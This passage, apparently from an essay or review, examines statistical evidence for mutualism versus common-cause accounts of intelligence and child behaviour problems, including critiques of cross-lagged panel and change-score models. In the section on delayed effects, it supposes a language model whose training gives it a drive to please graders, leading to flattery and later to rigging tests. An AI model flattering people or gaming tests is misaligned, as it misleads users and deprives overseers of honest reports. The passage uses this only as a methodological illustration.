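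A result like this could mean that the questions changed their meaning as the respondents grew older, or that the problems really became more closely connected, as mutualism predicts. If researchers treat every change in the general factor's loadings as a fault in measurement, they rule out mutualism before testing it. It is better to check invariance separately for each behaviour, using several items that measure only that behaviour, and then let the correlations between behaviours vary.

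### Children's abilities

Studies of infants provide some evidence for an early period of integration. Van der Maas and colleagues cite work by Rose, Feldman and Jankowski, who tested infants at 7 and 12 months and found much lower correlations between tests than researchers usually find in older children. *Exploring predictors at toddler age of distinct profiles of attentional functioning* reports correlations at 18 and 24 months for children born preterm or at full term. The significant correlations were only 0.15 to 0.28 between measures from different instruments, and 0.24 to 0.55 within the Bayley scales, a standard set of developmental tests for infants. These ranges exclude nonsignificant correlations, so the typical values were probably lower.

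Such weak correlations do not fit well with a strong common cause that acts from birth. But a common cause that grows stronger with age would explain them as well as mutualism does, and so would unreliable tests. Most parts of an adult intelligence test also have no equivalent for infants, so a comparison between infants and schoolchildren can hardly satisfy measurement invariance.

Another well-known finding, that test scores predict adult scores better as children get older, does not help to decide between the accounts. In 1949 Bayley reported almost no correlation between test performance in the first three years of life and performance at 18. Later in childhood the correlation with adult scores rises to between 0.40 and 0.80. Mutualism can explain this rise, because early scores in the model depend on starting levels and growth rates, which do not affect the final levels. But van der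 Maas and colleagues found the same rise in their common-cause simulation, because it results from logistic growth rather than from the links.

Gignac's test covered a much wider range of ages, estimating ωₕ for age groups from 2.5 to 90 years, with 5,200 people in all. ωₕ increased weakly up to about age 10. The average loading on the general factor suggested that much, and perhaps all, of the increase came from differences in the number of subtests. Gignac concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, but noted important limitations.

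Gignac's result counts against the idea that the correlations grow slowly through childhood. It provides little evidence about the first two and a half years, when they might already have formed. Mutualism with links of 0.065 produces correlations that early, but they are far too high. To fit Gignac's result, a mutualism model would need to produce correlations that form early and level off at a moderate size, and none of the published simulations does this.

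Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) respond to both this result and Gignac's later objection about the pattern of mutual influences by citing one rebuttal, *Comment on "Residual group-level factor associations"* (Van der Maas and Kan, 2016). But the rebuttal's abstract describes simulations that address only the later objection, so the evidence on age needs a separate answer.

Other studies of children and adolescents mostly agree with Gignac that there is no large trend, but the older literature is inconsistent. In 1970, Reinert reviewed more than 50 studies. Some found integration, some found differentiation, some found one followed by the other, and many found no pattern. When Carroll reanalysed 12 data sets in 1993, he nearly always found the same number of factors at each age.

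*Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), a systematic review by Breit and colleagues, included only methodologically sound studies, 51 in total from 33 reports, with 264,300 participants. It found no support for differentiation with age in children or adolescents. It found some evidence of integration in adolescents, but the effects were negligible. *General Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities in Adolescence* (2020) provides some of this evidence. Correlations between abilities rose with age in one sample, and this result largely replicated in a second.

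The review found much better support for the idea that tests correlate less strongly among people who score higher. This complicates comparisons between ages, because a sample that loses its lower-scoring members over time will show weaker correlations even if the relationship between abilities hasn't changed for anyone.

*Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) followed 17,979 American children from the start of kindergarten, at an average age of about five and a half, to the end of fifth grade. The children took tests of mathematics, reading, science, working memory and cognitive flexibility up to seven times. Because the study tested the same children repeatedly, differences between generations cannot explain the trends. The researchers fitted one general factor to all the scores, plus a specific factor for each subject area.

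Loadings on the general factor showed no consistent trend. The loading fell from 0.88 to 0.84 for mathematics, rose from 0.81 to 0.83 for reading, and fell from 0.72 to 0.60 for working memory. Multiplying the loadings for two abilities gives the approximate correlation that the general factor produced between them. This correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.70 for mathematics and reading, and from 0.63 to 0.51 for mathematics and working memory. Any integration had evidently finished by the age of five.

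Meanwhile, the specific loadings rose from −0.03 to 0.38 for mathematics and from 0.08 to 0.51 for working memory. Bardach and colleagues interpret this as investment, in which children develop specific skills by applying their general ability to particular subjects. However, each specific factor represents what a child's scores in one subject have in common across all seven occasions, beyond general ability, so a low loading in kindergarten may instead mean that children had early strengths in mathematics that did not last.

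The same study contains two clear examples of false trends. The loading of science on the general factor rose from 0.71 to 0.77 between kindergarten and first grade, while the reliability of the science test rose from 0.73 to 0.84. The change in reliability alone would have raised the loading to 0.76, so it accounts for almost all of the increase. In second grade, a computerised version that scored speed as well as accuracy replaced the card-sorting test of cognitive flexibility. That year, the test's loading on the general factor rose from 0.45 to 0.54, and its specific loading rose from 0.11 to 0.39.

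Correlations can also rise when abilities are declining. *Cognitive dedifferentiation in later life* reports that cognitive skills became more strongly correlated between the ages of 70 and 82 in a group of Scots born in 1936. The rate of this change across the group closely followed the rate of cognitive decline. A common cause such as general brain ageing could explain the pattern, but so could mutual dependence, if losing one ability makes it harder to maintain the others.

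### Behaviour problems

Children who have one kind of psychological problem often have others. As with intelligence, researchers summarise the correlations with a general factor, which they call p, and disagree about what it represents. It may reflect a shared vulnerability, or the problems may lead to one another. For example, aggression can make a child lose friends and do worse at school, which can lead to depression. This research is more relevant than intelligence research to the alignment of language models, because the scores describe how children tend to behave rather than what they are able to do.

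Murray, Eisner and Ribeaud (2016), in *The Development of the General Factor of Psychopathology*, analysed teachers' ratings of 1,572 children in Zurich, collected on eight occasions between the ages of 7 and 15. They used only the 39 questions that appeared on every occasion, which avoids comparing scores from different sets of questions. They expected ωₕ to rise if symptoms reinforced one another, and to fall if a general vulnerability gradually turned into more specific problems.

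| Age | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ωₕ for the general factor | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Murray and colleagues concluded that neither process governs development in this period, because ωₕ showed no systematic trend. They note that the correlations may have formed before age 7, and that teachers' ratings of older children may be less reliable, which would hide a real increase. In addition, the same teacher answered all 39 questions about a child, so a generally good or bad impression of the child would affect every answer and act as a common cause from the first set of ratings onwards.

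In a questionnaire this long, ωₕ also depends only weakly on the strength of the correlations. At age 7 the general factor accounted for 59% of the variance in total scores and the four specific factors for another 36%, leaving only about 5% for error, so ωₕ depended almost entirely on the balance between general and specific factors. If all the correlations among the questions had been half as large, ωₕ would have been roughly 0.53 instead of 0.59 (assuming that the factors explain slightly over half the variance of a typical answer). The correlations could therefore have changed considerably while ωₕ stayed within the range that Murray and colleagues describe as relatively constant.

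McElroy, Belsky and colleagues (2017), in *Developmental stability of general and specific factors of psychopathology*, started at a younger age, following 1,253 American children from age 2 to 14. The children's mothers completed a symptom checklist nine times over that period. Explained common variance, the general factor's share of the variance due to the general and specific factors together, stayed between 0.60 and 0.71, again with no clear trend.

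This measure cannot detect a uniform rise in correlations. If every factor explains twice as much variance, the top and bottom of the fraction both double and the result stays the same. McElroy and colleagues found that general overlap kept its share relative to overlap within particular kinds of problem. This is evidence against general overlap growing at the expense of specific overlap, which they took mutualism to predict. But as Murray and colleagues note, mutualism can strengthen both at once if links are stronger within each kind of problem than between kinds. The mothers also completed a different version of the checklist when the children were 2 and 3, and the study did not test measurement invariance.

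McElroy and colleagues suggest that the two processes may run at the same time and cancel out. They support this with cross-lagged effects, which relate a child's score on one factor to their score on a different factor on the next occasion, controlling for the second factor's earlier value. Children who scored high on the general factor tended to score higher on specific factors later, with effects of 0.08 to 0.25. The effects of anxiety and depression, or of aggression and rule-breaking, on the later general factor were 0.06 to 0.17. Cancelling out is possible, but a flat curve is not evidence for it, so the cross-lagged effects are their only evidence.

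Studies that examine the correlations directly often find a rise. *Continuity of Psychopathology Throughout Adolescence and Young Adulthood* reviews several such studies, most of which found that different problems increasingly occurred together as children grew older, while the effect of one problem on another at a later age stayed the same or weakened. The review concludes that rising correlations support mutualism only if these later effects also become stronger.

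Mutualism requires one behaviour to affect the later growth of another, but that effect does not have to increase with age. In the simulations of van der Maas and colleagues, the links keep the same strength throughout development, and the correlations still build up from zero.

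## Change-score models and the vocabulary and reasoning studies

If two abilities strengthen each other, people who are ahead on one should later gain more on the other. Psychologists can look for this by testing the same people more than once. They often use the latent change score model, which treats the change between two occasions as a variable to be predicted. The best-known studies of this kind measured vocabulary and reasoning, and supporters of mutualism cite them as evidence against a general factor that causes development.

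### The change equation

Suppose some children take a vocabulary test and a reasoning test in two successive years. A child's change in reasoning is the second reasoning score minus the first. The model predicts this change from both of the child's earlier scores:

change in reasoning = constant + self-feedback × earlier reasoning + coupling × earlier vocabulary

A second equation, with its own three numbers, predicts the change in vocabulary.

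Self-feedback is the effect of an ability's level on its own later change. *Dynamical Properties and Conceptual Interpretation of Latent Change Score Models* (Cáncer, Estrada and colleagues, 2021) explains that negative self-feedback produces growth that slows as it approaches a limit, while positive self-feedback produces growth that accelerates. Negative values can also come from chance, because people who scored unusually well on the first occasion through luck tend to do worse on the second.

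The coupling is the relevant number for testing mutualism. If it is positive, among children with the same reasoning score, those with larger vocabularies gain more in reasoning.

A latent change-score model can remove measurement error, as the word "latent" suggests, if there are several tests of each ability. Most of the studies below used only one test of each, so the latent change was the difference between two scores, including their errors.

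The couplings are closely related to the interaction matrix M in the mutualism model of van der Maas and colleagues. In that model, process i grows at the rate (aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ)(Kᵢ + Mᵢⱼxⱼ − xᵢ) when it has one partner, j. Near the end of growth the first bracket hardly changes, so we can treat it as a fixed number c. The growth rate is then

cKᵢ − cxᵢ + cMᵢⱼxⱼ

The change-score model has the same form as the change equation. Its self-feedback is −c and its coupling is cMᵢⱼ, so dividing the coupling by the size of the self-feedback gives the link Mᵢⱼ. The match is only approximate when the two measurement occasions are far apart.

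The simplest change score model also differs from the mutualism model in giving everyone the same constant. That constant corresponds to cKᵢ, so the model leaves out the differences in K that mutualism treats as the source of people's differences in ability. Cáncer and colleagues describe versions in which each person has their own constant, but two occasions are too few to estimate them, so a study with only two has to use the same constant for everyone.

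### Three theories as three models

Under mutualism, both couplings should be positive. Under the common-cause account, only g changes, both scores follow it, and there are no couplings.

Investment theory lies between them. The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, which is acquired knowledge. He proposed that people invest fluid ability in acquiring knowledge. Reasoning should therefore increase later gains in vocabulary, but vocabulary should not increase later gains in reasoning. Some earlier tests of the theory found the predicted effect, some found no effect, and some found only the reverse effect.

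The investment model is the mutualism model with one coupling set to zero, so researchers can test directly whether the extra coupling improves the fit. The g-factor model has a different structure, so researchers compare it with the others using two measures, the AIC and BIC. Both fall when a model fits the data better and rise when it has more adjustable parameters, so lower values are better.

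### The 2017 study

Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, fitted all three models to the same data from participants aged 14 to 25. In the vocabulary test, participants explained the meaning of words that an examiner read out. In the reasoning test, they chose which of five options completed a visual pattern.

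The original paper reported 785 participants, 566 of whom took the tests again about a year and a half later. After publication, Kievit learned of minor scoring errors in the data and reran the analyses, but none of the conclusions changed. The *Corrigendum* (2019) gives 784 participants and 563 retests, and its figures appear below.

| Model | Couplings | χ² | Degrees of freedom | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
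| g factor | none | 28.99 | 3 | 0.105 |
| Investment | reasoning to vocabulary | 26.48 | 3 | 0.100 |
| Mutualism | both directions | 0.33 | 2 | 0.000 |

χ² measures the mismatch between the model and the data. For a correct model it should be close to the degrees of freedom, which count the ways in which the data could contradict the model. RMSEA is another measure of misfit, and researchers usually regard values below 0.05 as good.

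Adding the coupling from vocabulary to reasoning reduced χ² by 22.8, far more than one extra parameter would by chance. Kievit and colleagues calculated from the AIC values that the mutualism model was about 24.5 million times as likely as the other two to be the best model.

The estimated equations, in points on each test, were

change in reasoning = 8.43 − 0.375 × earlier reasoning + 0.052 × earlier vocabulary

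change in vocabulary = 4.92 − 0.156 × earlier vocabulary + 0.162 × earlier reasoning

If two people have the same reasoning score but one scores 7.8 points (one standard deviation) higher on vocabulary, the model predicts that the person with the higher vocabulary score will gain 0.41 points more in reasoning. A reasoning score one standard deviation higher predicts an extra 0.52 points of vocabulary gain. These effects are small, but average scores on each test rose by only about 0.6 points between the two occasions.

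In standardised units, the coupling was 0.203 from vocabulary to reasoning and 0.155 from reasoning to vocabulary, and the corresponding self-feedbacks were −0.602 and −0.362. By the conversion above, the links in M would be about 0.34 and 0.43. Equal links of 0.27 would produce a correlation of 0.5, and the two tests correlated at 0.37 on the first occasion, so the couplings, if real, are more than strong enough to explain the correlation.

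Kievit and colleagues suggest several ways vocabulary could help reasoning. People with better verbal skills may find it easier to divide a problem into parts and keep them in mind. A large vocabulary may make someone look able, so that schools give them harder work. The reasoning test may also partly measure verbal strategies.

They think g and mutualism most likely operate together, with development amplifying differences that exist from an early age. Their main conclusion is that a model of intellectual development without couplings "is incomplete".

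### What the fit of the models shows

The near-perfect fit of the mutualism model is not evidence for mutualism. Two tests on two occasions give a model 14 statistics to fit: four means, four variances and six covariances. The mutualism model has 14 adjustable parameters, so it would fit any such data perfectly.

The model's two degrees of freedom come from age, which it allows to affect the first scores but not the later changes. When Kievit and colleagues removed this restriction, χ² fell from 0.33 to zero. The good fit therefore shows only that age did not help predict the changes among people with the same earlier scores. The evidence for the couplings comes entirely from how much worse the other models fit.

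The g-factor model assumed that age affected the tests only through g, which the common-cause account does not require. One test might improve faster with age than the other for reasons unrelated to g. Kievit and colleagues therefore fitted two alternative versions. The mutualism model's BIC was better by 29.4 in the original comparison, but by only 7.3 when age could affect both g and the individual tests. By the usual approximation, this reduces the odds in favour of mutualism from about 2.4 million to one to about 38 to one. That is still good evidence against the less restricted g-factor model, but most of the original difference in BIC came from the treatment of age.

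A defender of common causes could relax the model further, for example by adding a second common cause or letting each skill also grow independently. Two tests are too few to examine such models, because with only one correlation per occasion, researchers cannot separate a general factor from anything else the two tests share.

### Replication in younger children

In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019), Kievit, Hofman and Nation repeated the analysis with 227 children, whom Nation had tested at about ages 6, 7 and 8. The children took the same two kinds of test as the older participants. Kievit received the children's data only after a journal had accepted the 2017 paper, so the earlier results could not have been chosen to match those data.

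The models ranked in the same order, with the g-factor model fitting worst and the mutualism model fitting best (χ² = 9.8 on 8 degrees of freedom). The third occasion makes this a more demanding test, because the model no longer has enough parameters to fit every possible dataset. Dropping the coupling from vocabulary to reasoning raised χ² by 36.2.

The researchers also tested whether their comparison would favour the g-factor model if that model were true. They generated 1,000 artificial data sets of the same size from a g-factor model and fitted both models to each. The g-factor model had the better AIC in 999 of them. In another simulation, they found that a study of this size would detect a coupling of 0.1 about 73% of the time, and one of 0.2 almost always.

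This simulation answers the worry that the mutualism model wins only because it is more flexible. All the artificial data came from the strict common-cause model, so the simulation doesn't show how often mutualism would win if scores came from a looser one.

In the 2017 paper, Kievit and colleagues had predicted that couplings would be stronger earlier in life and self-feedback weaker. The standardised couplings fit the first prediction:

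| Age | Time between tests | Vocabulary to reasoning | Reasoning to vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 1 year | 0.33, then 0.45 | 0.22, then 0.28 |
| 14 to 25 | about 1.5 years | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The apparent increase between the children's first and second years comes from standardisation. The researchers set the raw couplings to be equal in both years, and they were about 0.27 in each direction. The difference between the age groups also appears in the raw couplings, which were only 0.05 and 0.16 in the older sample.

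The prediction about self-feedback was less well supported. In the children, vocabulary had weaker self-feedback in standardised units but stronger in raw points, at around −0.25 compared with −0.16.

The equation of van der Maas and colleagues also does not predict stronger coupling in younger children. In it, the immediate effect of process j on the growth of process i is aᵢMᵢⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, which increases with xᵢ. If M stays the same, couplings over short intervals should become stronger as abilities grow. The replication therefore supports Kievit and colleagues' additional hypothesis that abilities are more malleable when they are changing quickly.

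Because the children were measured on three occasions, the researchers could also fit a model that estimates each child's starting level and rate of growth in each ability. Children who started with better vocabulary improved faster in reasoning (0.43), and children who started with better reasoning improved faster in vocabulary (0.51). Both this model and the change score model support coupling in both directions. However, reasoning had the larger effect in this model, while vocabulary had the larger standardised effect in the change score model, which led the researchers to conclude that vocabulary was relatively dominant.

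### Children with poor language

In *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non-verbal reasoning in children*, Griffiths, Kievit and Norbury (2022) asked whether the couplings also exist in children with language disorder. Some earlier studies of reading had suggested that a disorder can prevent such coupling. In one, reading affected later IQ among typical readers but not among poor readers.

Griffiths and colleagues followed 501 children in Surrey, England, and deliberately included a large number with poor language skills. The children took the tests at average ages of about 8, 11 and 13. For vocabulary, they chose which of four pictures matched a spoken word, and for reasoning, they copied patterns with coloured blocks. Only 196 took part in the last round, partly because schools closed during the Covid-19 pandemic.

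The mutualism model again fitted well. The couplings from vocabulary to reasoning were 0.22 over the first interval and 0.33 over the second, and those from reasoning to vocabulary were 0.17 and 0.29. Removing either direction made the fit much worse. Griffiths and colleagues did not fit a g-factor model, so the study supports coupling in both directions over coupling in only one, but does not compare mutualism with a common cause.

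The study found no difference in coupling between the 129 children with language disorder and the other 372. It could have missed a difference, because only 55 of the children with language disorder had scores from the last occasion and the overall estimates were already imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the coupling of 0.33 ran from 0.06 to 0.61.

Griffiths and colleagues point out that their couplings lie between those for younger children and those for adolescents, as expected if coupling weakens with age. But each coupling applies to a particular interval, and the intervals differed between studies. The average gap was 39 months and then 19 months in their study, 12 months in the younger sample, and 18 months in the older one. These studies could therefore produce different couplings even if the abilities influenced each other equally strongly at every age.

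### Couplings without any influence

Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023) challenged the 2017 study most directly, in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*. They argued that the couplings may result from regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. If a professional darts player and a beginner both score 15 in one round, the professional will probably improve more in the next, even though neither has become more skilled. In the same way, a person with a large vocabulary but an average reasoning score may have had a bad day on the reasoning test.

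The change score model makes this kind of comparison because it compares people with the same earlier score. Sorjonen and colleagues reanalysed the 2017 data without controlling for the earlier score on the ability that was changing. The association between vocabulary and later change in reasoning fell from 0.203 to −0.022. They show that the two results are consistent:

0.203 + 0.374 × (−0.602) = −0.022

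People with larger vocabularies also tended to have higher reasoning scores (the correlation was 0.374), and higher reasoning scores predicted smaller gains in reasoning. This almost exactly cancels the positive effect of vocabulary on reasoning gains. People with larger vocabularies therefore did not gain more in reasoning overall, but they did gain more than people with smaller vocabularies who had the same reasoning score. The same calculation for the effect of reasoning on vocabulary gives about 0.02.

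The researchers also ran the model backwards in time, predicting the change from each person's second score to their first. They argued that if vocabulary increases later reasoning, the sign of its effect should reverse. Instead, the effect remained positive, though it was weak and not statistically significant.

However, both checks can reject a genuine influence. Suppose two abilities have finished growing and only fluctuate around settled levels. On each occasion, each ability's deviation from its level is 0.7 times its own previous deviation, plus 0.1 times the other's previous deviation, plus its own random disturbance. The true coupling is therefore 0.1 in each direction, but without controlling for the earlier score, the association with later change is only 0.016. In the backwards analysis, the effect is 0.07, with the same sign as before.

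The reanalysis therefore shows only that the 2017 couplings could arise without either ability influencing the other. Sorjonen and colleagues say that it does not refute mutualism. They also accept that the growth model in the 2019 study should be less vulnerable to this problem, because its positive effects appeared without controlling for the earlier score.

The growth model's results could still have another explanation. Suppose some children have parents who read and do puzzles with them. These children may start ahead in both vocabulary and reasoning and also improve faster in both. Each ability would then predict growth in the other, even if neither affected the other.

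One result counts against this explanation. If good homes were responsible, children who started ahead in vocabulary should also have gained more in vocabulary. Kievit and colleagues found that letting the starting level of each ability predict its own growth did not improve the model. This is probably the best evidence for coupling in any of the vocabulary and reasoning studies. It is not conclusive, because children who are already ahead on a test may have less room to improve, which could hide the effect.

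Unmeasured abilities could also affect the results. If working memory helps both vocabulary and reasoning to grow, a study that leaves it out may overestimate the couplings between them or find couplings that do not exist. This problem arises under mutualism too, since that account involves many interacting abilities. In both studies, the changes in vocabulary and reasoning remained correlated after the model accounted for the couplings, at 0.10 in the older sample and 0.30 in the children. Kievit and colleagues note that unmeasured abilities could be responsible.

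A common cause would also make changes correlate, but correlated changes do not by themselves favour a common cause. *A comparison of latent variable (g-Factor) and mutualistic network models* (Hofman, 2024) shows that such correlations also appear in a purely mutualistic system when researchers measure only some of the abilities or test too rarely. The paper concludes that g and mutualism could both contribute.

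### Tests with other abilities

*Evolving networks of human intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and van der Maas, 2021) lists six studies as comparative evidence for mutualism over g. Two are the vocabulary and reasoning studies by Kievit and colleagues, and two more use data from Math Garden, a Dutch website where children practise arithmetic. The other two do not track development.

Hofman describes one of the Math Garden studies he carried out with Kievit, van der Maas and others. They analysed counting and addition in 11,980 pupils, and multiplication and division in 12,368. Each pupil had up to three scores from one school year. They compared five models: a g factor, no coupling, coupling in one direction, coupling in the other, and coupling in both. They concluded that describing the data accurately required coupling.

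In the simulations, both the g-factor model and the model without coupling fit better than the mutualism model when the true coupling was zero, while the mutualism model fit best when it was above 0.1. The large samples and additional competing models make this a stronger comparison than the 2017 study. But the skills in each pair are closely related, and schools decide when to teach them. A class that spends a term on arithmetic could improve in both skills without either one helping the other.

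*Modeling person-specific development of math skills in continuous time* (Ou, Hofman and colleagues, 2019) fitted the original mutualism equation itself to daily counting and addition ratings from 2,485 children, each of whom had practised both skills on at least 20 days. Both links between the skills were positive, at 0.48 and 0.58. The mutualism model fitted far better than the g-factor model, with an AIC of 388,982 compared with 472,909.

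The g-factor model was a weak comparison, however. It used one growth curve for both skills and estimated almost equal loadings, so it predicted nearly the same growth in each, but addition ratings rose by about 3 points and counting ratings by about 1. The model treated the discrepancy as measurement error. It estimated the error variance in counting at 4.9, although the total variance of the children's counting ratings was only about 1.5 at the start. Two unlinked growth curves might have fitted much better, but the researchers did not report such a model.

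The size of the links is also uncertain. Some of the original ratings were negative, so Ou and colleagues added 20 to the counting scale and 25 to the addition scale. The mutualism equation multiplies the levels of the two skills, so different constants could change the estimated links.

A German study, *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement* (Fiedler, Barton and Kipman, 2025), followed 1,726 pupils from first to fourth grade and reached the opposite conclusion. It found that cognitive ability predicted later mathematics, but concluded that mathematics did not have a comparable effect on later cognitive ability. This is closer to investment theory than to mutualism.

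The evidence for a one-way effect is weak. Adding the effects of mathematics on cognitive ability significantly improved the fit, but Fiedler and colleagues discounted these effects because all were below 0.20, their chosen cut-off for practical relevance. The couplings in the 2017 study would also fall below this cut-off, since the effects of one standard deviation in one ability on the other's later score are only about 0.14 and 0.07. Fiedler and colleagues also analysed only the 366 children with complete data, and even their best model of both abilities fitted poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.14.

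The most recent dispute concerns a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues, who tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times. They concluded that fluid intelligence and associative learning, the ability to connect pieces of information, reinforce each other. In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) could not obtain the original data, so they simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models to it.

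The type of model Ren and colleagues used showed a positive effect of 0.29 from associative learning to later fluid intelligence, but no significant effect in the other direction. A change-score model that did not control for the earlier score on the changing ability showed no effect in either direction. Two models that ran backwards in time showed positive effects, which Sorjonen and colleagues again interpret as a sign of spurious results. The last model included no effects between the abilities and explained the correlations by each child's stable levels and by temporary conditions that affected both tests.

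All five models fitted the data very well. Sorjonen and colleagues recommend withholding judgement when reasonable models give conflicting results, as these do. The influence may still exist, but three rounds of tests on 160 children cannot distinguish mutual reinforcement from shared conditions.

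## How lagged effects arise without any influence

A common cause can produce the lagged effects from which the vocabulary and reasoning studies infer influence, even when neither ability influences the other. It can also make either ability seem to lead.

### The cross-lagged panel model

Psychologists usually study mutual influence with the cross-lagged panel model. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, cites a review of 270 articles in which it made up more than 90% of the models used for this purpose. For two behaviours, X and Y, its equations are

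Xₜ = a₁ + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + c₁Yₜ₋₁ + residual

Yₜ = a₂ + b₂Yₜ₋₁ + c₂Xₜ₋₁ + residual

The b coefficients describe how far each behaviour persists from one occasion to the next. The cross-lagged effect of X on Y, c₂, is the expected difference in later Y for each extra unit of earlier X, among people with the same earlier Y. Subtracting earlier Y from both sides of the second equation gives the equation for change in a change-score model, with c₂ as the coupling. The problems below therefore affect couplings too.

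As with couplings, mutualism predicts that c₁ and c₂ are both positive, while the common-cause account predicts that both are zero. But the prediction of zero holds only if the equations include the common cause, measured without error. Researchers normally have only X and Y, which are imperfect indicators of that cause.

The model replaced a cruder method. Researchers compared the raw correlation between earlier X and later Y with the one between earlier Y and later X, and took the larger to show which behaviour led. This method, which Rogosa criticised in 1980, can mislead even when the tests measure both behaviours perfectly. Suppose X and Y correlate at 0.5 and neither affects the other, but X correlates at 0.9 with its own later value and Y at only 0.5 with its own. Earlier Y then correlates at 0.45 with later X, and earlier X at 0.25 with later Y, so Y seems to lead, but only because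 X is more stable.

The cross-lagged panel model correctly estimates zero effect in both directions here, and Usami names Rogosa's critique as one reason the model became popular. Replication Index's *Why Most Cross-Lagged Models Are False* (2020) instead says that the critique attacked the panel model and that psychologists ignored it for forty years. Usami's account better matches what Rogosa criticized, but the newer panel model has serious problems of its own.

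### One factor and two imperfect tests

Suppose a single factor drives both behaviours, and its correlation with itself from one occasion to the next is 0.9. Test X measures one behaviour with a reliability of 0.9, and test Y measures the other with a reliability of 0.5. The rest of each score is random error, independent from one occasion to the next, and neither behaviour affects the other.

All the correlations follow from these three numbers:

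| Correlation | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| X with Y, same occasion | √(0.9 × 0.5) | 0.671 |
| Earlier X with later Y, or earlier Y with later X | 0.9 × 0.671 | 0.604 |
| Earlier X with later X | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.810 |
| Earlier Y with later Y | 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.450 |

Cao (2026), in *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model*, gives the formula for the standardised cross-lagged effect, which comes from a 2015 paper by Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman. For the effect of X on Y it is

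(r₁ − r₀q) / (1 − r₀²)

where r₀ is the correlation between X and Y on the same occasion, r₁ is the correlation of earlier X with later Y, and q is the correlation of Y with itself across the two occasions (its retest correlation). The two effects are

X to Y: (0.604 − 0.671 × 0.450) / (1 − 0.450) = 0.55

Y to X: (0.604 − 0.671 × 0.810) / (1 − 0.450) = 0.11

An investigator would conclude that the behaviours reinforce each other and that X leads, although neither influences the other. A larger sample would only make the estimates more precise. With 200 people, the smaller effect would already be about two standard errors from zero.

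The effects appear because each test carries information about the factor that the other lacks. Controlling for earlier Y only partly holds a person's starting point constant, because half the variance in Y is error. Among people with the same Y score, those with higher X scores tend to have more of the factor, so their Y scores tend to be higher next time. Earlier Y adds little to the prediction of later X, because earlier X already measures the factor well.

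X seems to lead only because it is the more reliable test. With these assumptions, the ratio of the two effects equals the ratio of the two error variances, here 0.5 to 0.1. If both tests had a reliability of 0.7, the effect would be 0.37 in each direction, which would look like balanced mutualism. *The Spurious Prospective Associations Model (SPAM)* describes a similar case, in which one overarching trait affects two characteristics and the model predicts false effects in both directions.

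Better tests help but do not remove the problem. If a factor has stability s and its loadings stay the same, earlier X correlates with later Y at s × r₀, so the formula becomes

effect of X on Y = r₀(s − q) / (1 − r₀²)

The effect is positive whenever the factor is more stable than the Y scores. Measurement error lowers the retest correlation q, and so does any real part of Y that is specific to Y and changes faster than the factor. Suppose two tests have no measurement error, and half of each test's variance comes from a shared factor with stability 0.9 and half from a part specific to that test with stability 0.5. The estimated effect is still 0.13 in each direction. It would be zero only if the specific parts were exactly as stable as the factor.

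The formula also gives a rough check on the 2017 study by Kievit and colleagues. Its published coefficients imply retest correlations of about 0.79 for reasoning and 0.90 for vocabulary. With these correlations, a perfectly stable common factor would produce a false effect of about 0.09 from vocabulary to later reasoning and 0.04 from reasoning to later vocabulary. The study's couplings amount to about 0.14 and 0.07 respectively, so a common factor could account for more than half of each. It would also make vocabulary seem to lead reasoning. The remainder could be real influence, sampling error or a growing effect of the factor on the tests.

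*The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* tested the model on randomly selected pairs of variables from a large longitudinal study. The pairs had correlations between 0.20 and 0.70, and the model almost always indicated causal effects. A positive cross-lagged effect between two correlated behaviours is therefore very weak evidence for mutualism, because we would expect one whether or not the behaviours reinforce each other.

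### A factor that reaches one behaviour sooner

A common cause may take longer to affect some behaviours than others. For example, if training gives a language model a drive to please graders, that drive might produce flattery well before it produces test-rigging, which requires more skill. Flattery would then predict later test-rigging without contributing to it.

Suppose X reflects the factor's current level and Y reflects its level one occasion earlier. If the factor again has stability 0.9 and both tests measure without error, the cross-lagged effect is 1 from X to Y and 0 from Y to X. We would see the same effects if X were the only cause of Y. If both tests instead have reliability 0.7, the effects are 0.50 from X to Y and 0.28 from Y to X. Without the delay, these less reliable tests would give 0.37 in each direction.

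More accurate tests make this error worse, because they show the false ordering more clearly. Measuring more often can show the delay in more detail, but the delay is still compatible with both explanations. Measuring other behaviours that the drive should also affect helps more. If flattery causes test-rigging, it should predict test-rigging better than other early signs of the drive do.

### Gaps longer than the effect

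Cross-lagged effects also depend on the time between occasions. Suppose X and Y each persist at 0.5 from month to month, and X raises Y in the following month by 0.2. The effect that researchers would estimate is

| Months between occasions | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-lagged effect of X on Y | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.001 |

A study that measures once a year can miss an influence that operates from month to month. Long gaps can also make indirect influence look direct. If X affects Z within a month and Z affects Y in the next, a study with measurements two months apart will show an effect of X on Y even when it controls for Z at the earlier measurement.

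When an influence acts much faster than the gap between measurements, it appears mainly as a correlation between X and Y on the same occasion. The cross-lagged effects may then point the wrong way. Suppose X affects Y within days, researchers test people once a year, and the true level of X accounts for 80% of the variance in Y scores. If the true level of X correlates at 0.8 from one year to the next and the test of X has a reliability of 0.4, the estimated effect is 0.13 from X to Y but 0.40 from Y to X. The estimate from Y to X is larger, even though X is the cause, because Y scores measure the true level of X better than the test of X does.

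### Stable differences between people

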